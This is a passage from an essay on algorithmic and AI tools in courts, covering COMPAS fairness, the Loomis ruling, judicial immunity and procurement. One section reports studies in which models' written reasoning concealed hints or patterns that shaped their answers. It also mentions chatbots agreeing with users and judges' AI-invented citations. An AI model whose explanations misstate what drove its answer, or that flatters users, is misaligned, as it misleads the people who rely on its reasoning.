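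Northpointe's measure has a different weakness, because it relies on arrest records, which depend partly on where police patrol. High ratings could therefore predict arrests equally well in both groups but predict crime less well in one of them.

Removing sensitive information from the tool does not always make it fair either, and can make it less fair. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones, so a tool that counts age can affect the races differently without using race. The PSA gives the 21-year-old accused of burglary two points for his age alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite research showing that a tool that ignores gender can overestimate women's risk because it treats them like men.

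The formula also applies to a judge, or to anyone else who sorts people into two categories. If a judge was right about the same share of the people she jailed in each racial group, and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, she would have the same gap in false positives as the tool. Judges can also add their own racial bias, as the sentencing records from Virginia suggest.

Such a gap is much easier to find in a tool than in a judge. ProPublica could analyse thousands of scores from one formula, but a single judge may not hear enough cases for a reliable comparison, and nobody knows how the people she jailed would have behaved if released.

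Programmers can make AI meet one definition of fairness if they give up another, but somebody has to choose which definition to use. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that nobody can program AI to be fair because people do not agree on what fairness is. Judges also choose between definitions, usually without saying so and perhaps differently in each courtroom. A legislature could make that choice for an AI tool once and in public.

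### The case of Eric Loomis

Two months after ProPublica's investigation, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on whether judges could use COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors connected the car to a shooting, but he denied taking part in it. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years.

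Northpointe would not disclose how COMPAS calculated the scores because it considered the method a trade secret. Loomis's lawyer, Michael Rosenberg (2016), argued that this secrecy stopped a defendant from challenging the tool's scientific validity and so violated his right to due process. He also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. A lower appeal court sent both questions to the state's Supreme Court because so many judges were using COMPAS, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015).

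In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. They accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. On secrecy, they reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into his scores. He could therefore have corrected a conviction that was not his, but he could not find out how much each conviction affected his scores.

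The court limited how judges may use the scores. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel, a judge may use them to decide whether an offender is suitable for a programme outside prison and to set the terms of probation, but not to lengthen or shorten a sentence. The scores must come with warnings that the method is secret, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin and that some studies question whether it rates too many black offenders as high risk. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* in Urban Milwaukee adds that a judge who does not fully understand these limits could violate due process in a later case.

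It is unclear what a judge should do with such warnings. A judge who is told that a score may overstate a black offender's risk also needs to know by how much, and the secrecy makes that harder to find out. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

The rule that a score must not be the deciding factor is also hard to enforce. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, says in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the scores did not determine the outcome because other, independent factors supported it. But the judge needed the scores only if those factors were not enough, and in that case the scores decided the outcome. An appeal court will rarely be able to tell whether this happened, because a judge can nearly always list some other factors.

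Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The United States Supreme Court could have settled the question nationally, but in June 2017 it declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

Loomis's best objection was to secrecy, but risk-assessment tools do not have to be secret. Anyone can look up how the PSA assigns points, for example. His case is therefore a strong argument against courts buying secret tools, but a weak one against machines in general.

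### A score, a draft and an opinion

A published points table is unusually transparent. The 21-year-old can see exactly which recorded facts produced his seven points for risk of a new arrest, and that nothing else affected the total. But the table gives him little basis for a challenge. If he asks why his age should count against him, the answer is that other people his age are often arrested. The points explain only his score, so the judge still has to explain the bail decision.

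A language model can write the kind of reasons a lawyer would recognise, but those reasons may not be what produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in questions for the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time.

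Newer models may disclose more of what influences their answers. But the contradictory answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected raise the same doubt in law, because a lawyer found nothing unsound in the reasons given for either side. A model that can argue well for both parties can produce a respectable opinion for whichever outcome it happens to reach.

Judges' opinions have the same weakness. In Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant seemed to sway the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons, which discussed precedent and policy instead. They may not have been hiding anything, since someone who likes a defendant may honestly find the arguments in his favour more convincing.

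Whether this matters depends on what the reasons are for. A losing party who wants to appeal mainly needs an argument that a higher court can check. If the judgment against the tenant in the rent case ignores the roofer who heard her landlord agree to the deal, she can appeal on that ground, whoever wrote the judgment and whatever caused the result. A language model's reasons can serve this purpose about as well as a judge's.

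Written reasons are much less useful for finding hidden bias, because they are unlikely to disclose a judge's or model's bias. Volokh's test, which changes only the defendant's race and compares the rulings, is better suited to that.

| | Shows what produced the result | Gives a legal argument to answer | Allows a repeat with one fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA score | Yes, for the score only | No | Yes, even by hand |
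| COMPAS score | No | No | Only with the company's cooperation |
| Language model's written reasons | Not reliably | Yes | Yes, if the same version is still available |
| Judge's opinion | Not reliably | Yes | No |

Mystal considers justice the most "open-source" process in democratic government, since the public can watch a trial, read the judge's reasons and see other judges disagree with them. The war crimes experiment counts against this view, because nobody could have learned of the sympathy from the opinions. But Mystal's worry that a company could alter its product in secret is serious. If the supplier updated the model between the tenant's judgment and her appeal, nobody could repeat her case on the version that had decided it. A court would have to keep the old version, and a record of which version it used, at least until the time for appeals had passed.

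### Who answers for a wrong ruling

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada state judge in his family proceedings, for allegedly letting AI decide his case. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade rejected five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips replied that the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI had reviewed the motions and that Parlade had not checked its work.

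This evidence is weak. A hurried clerk or an ordinary word search could have missed the heading just as easily, and language models usually handle lower-case letters well. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada also counted this as at least Phillips's tenth federal lawsuit over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none of them.

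American judges have absolute immunity from damages suits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips, who sued Judge Parlade, argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judicial act. The federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed his claim on 12 August 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI*, quotes her reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute was about a case before Parlade. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all.

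Navarro's test depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not on how much thought went into it. Taylor's imaginary Judge Joe, who imposes whatever sentence a program recommends, would be as safe from a lawsuit as Judge Judy, who weighs each case herself. But Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that Navarro did not decide whether a judge may lawfully use AI in this way. Immunity exists so that judges can rule without fearing a lawsuit from every losing party, and Phillips's ten lawsuits show why they might want it.

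The usual remedy for a bad ruling is an appeal, which can correct the result without punishing the judge. Rulings drafted by a language model could weaken this remedy. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's findings about which witnesses told the truth, largely because the judge saw them testify. If a language model assessed a witness's honesty from a transcript, that reason no longer applies. The appeal court should then look at the witness's evidence afresh, but it will know to do so only if someone tells it about the draft.

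Discipline and public criticism target the judge instead. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew opinions that cited invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and that the judges had not caught the errors. After Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them, both had to explain what had happened. They were easy to hold to account because anyone can check whether a citation is real. A judge who signed a well-written draft without thinking about it would leave no such evidence. If her conduct were discovered, though, she might lose her post, as Virginia's coin-tossing judge did.

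Voters can also remove judges in many American states, including Nevada and Wisconsin, but they seldom know enough about a judge's rulings to use this power well. They are even less likely to know how she uses software. Federal judges and English judges do not face elections.

Human judges are therefore less accountable than people might expect, but each ruling has one person's name on it. With a machine, responsibility can be shared among so many people that nobody accepts it. If the tenant loses her home because a software update made the model overlook the roofer, the judge can reply that the court had approved the tool. The court service can point out that judges are responsible for what they sign, and the supplier's contract may limit its liability. An appeal might still save her home, but it would not settle which of them has to prevent similar mistakes.

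A machine's mistakes can be easier to find and correct than those of human judges, because it may repeat them consistently. When an appeal court corrects a judge, other judges may already have made the same mistake in cases that nobody appealed. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4.1 always applied the wrong state's law to accident claims in Wyoming. If it had been deciding real claims there, one successful appeal could have exposed the error in all of them. A court with good records could then find and reopen every affected case, provided it had the legal power to do so and somebody had a duty to look.

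### Who chooses the machine

Walsh wants society to choose which decisions to entrust to machines, but in practice courts make many of those choices when they buy software. According to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*, Natalie Byrom argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology companies without adequate regulation or oversight. Byrom, a former technology adviser to the court service of England and Wales, makes the argument in a 2026 report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a British research body.

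The courts used to prefer technology that the public sector built and owned. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”*, quotes Byrom's description of the move away from this as "delegation by default". The courts changed their approach because money was short, a £1 billion programme to digitise them had underperformed and generative AI was developing fast. None of these is a reason to think that a private company should shape how courts decide cases.

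Byrom gives the example of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that family judges use in a secure version. Its uses have emerged piecemeal through guidance, policy documents and speeches. Hilborne reports that Microsoft itself warns against using Copilot for anything that could affect a person's legal position. Transcribing a meeting probably wouldn't do so, but a summary of the evidence in a custody case that left something out could affect both parents' rights. Microsoft was more cautious than its customer here, so it would be wrong to put all the blame on technology companies.

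Private tools also influence disputes before they reach a judge. Byrom warns that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could make separating parents less willing to settle. A parent who gets bad legal advice from ChatGPT currently has no redress, because legal services regulation does not cover it.

The public would find it hard to judge whether these tools work. Sargeant (2026) counted 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or development in civil justice in England and Wales in *Artificial intelligence & justice*. Courts and other bodies are adopting AI much faster than researchers can produce independent evidence of how it affects the public, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. Sargeant adds that some judges use general tools such as ChatGPT and Claude informally. In those cases, one judge decides to use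 the tool, and there is no contract for anyone to inspect.

COMPAS shows how a tool bought for one purpose can become standard practice for another. Its developer has said he did not design it for sentencing, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Wisconsin's corrections department used it for decisions about treatment and supervision, and the scores were later included in reports for sentencing judges. The practice was widespread by the time the state's Supreme Court considered whether it was acceptable.

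A purchase can similarly settle what counts as fair. Suppose a county invites bids for a risk-assessment instrument. One company's tool has the same positive predictive value for every group, while another's has the same false positive rate for every group. The county buys the first because it is cheaper and works with the existing court software. It has then adopted Northpointe's definition of fairness over ProPublica's, perhaps without any official noticing that there was a choice between them.

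Courts can buy software on different terms. Dane County's bail formula included a decision about how much risk the county would tolerate, and elected officials could debate and change that decision. A parliament could go further and decide which rulings a machine may make and which measure of fairness it must meet. It could also forbid courts to buy a tool unless the supplier publishes how it works, lets independent researchers test it and keeps old versions for appeals. Some companies might refuse to bid under those rules, and the courts would have to pay more or do without the software.

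The state could also build the machines itself. That would avoid the problem of trade secrets, but the failures of the £1 billion programme are a reason to doubt that the state would build them well. State-built machines would also give the government more influence over courts in which it is often a party.

A parliament has more freedom to decide how courts use AI before the courts sign their contracts than afterwards. Once judges have arranged their work around a tool and the staff who used to do that work have left, rejecting the tool means paying to rebuild what the court gave up. Voters could still insist on that, but they would face much the same pressure as a claimant who accepts a machine's decision because she cannot wait two years for a judge.
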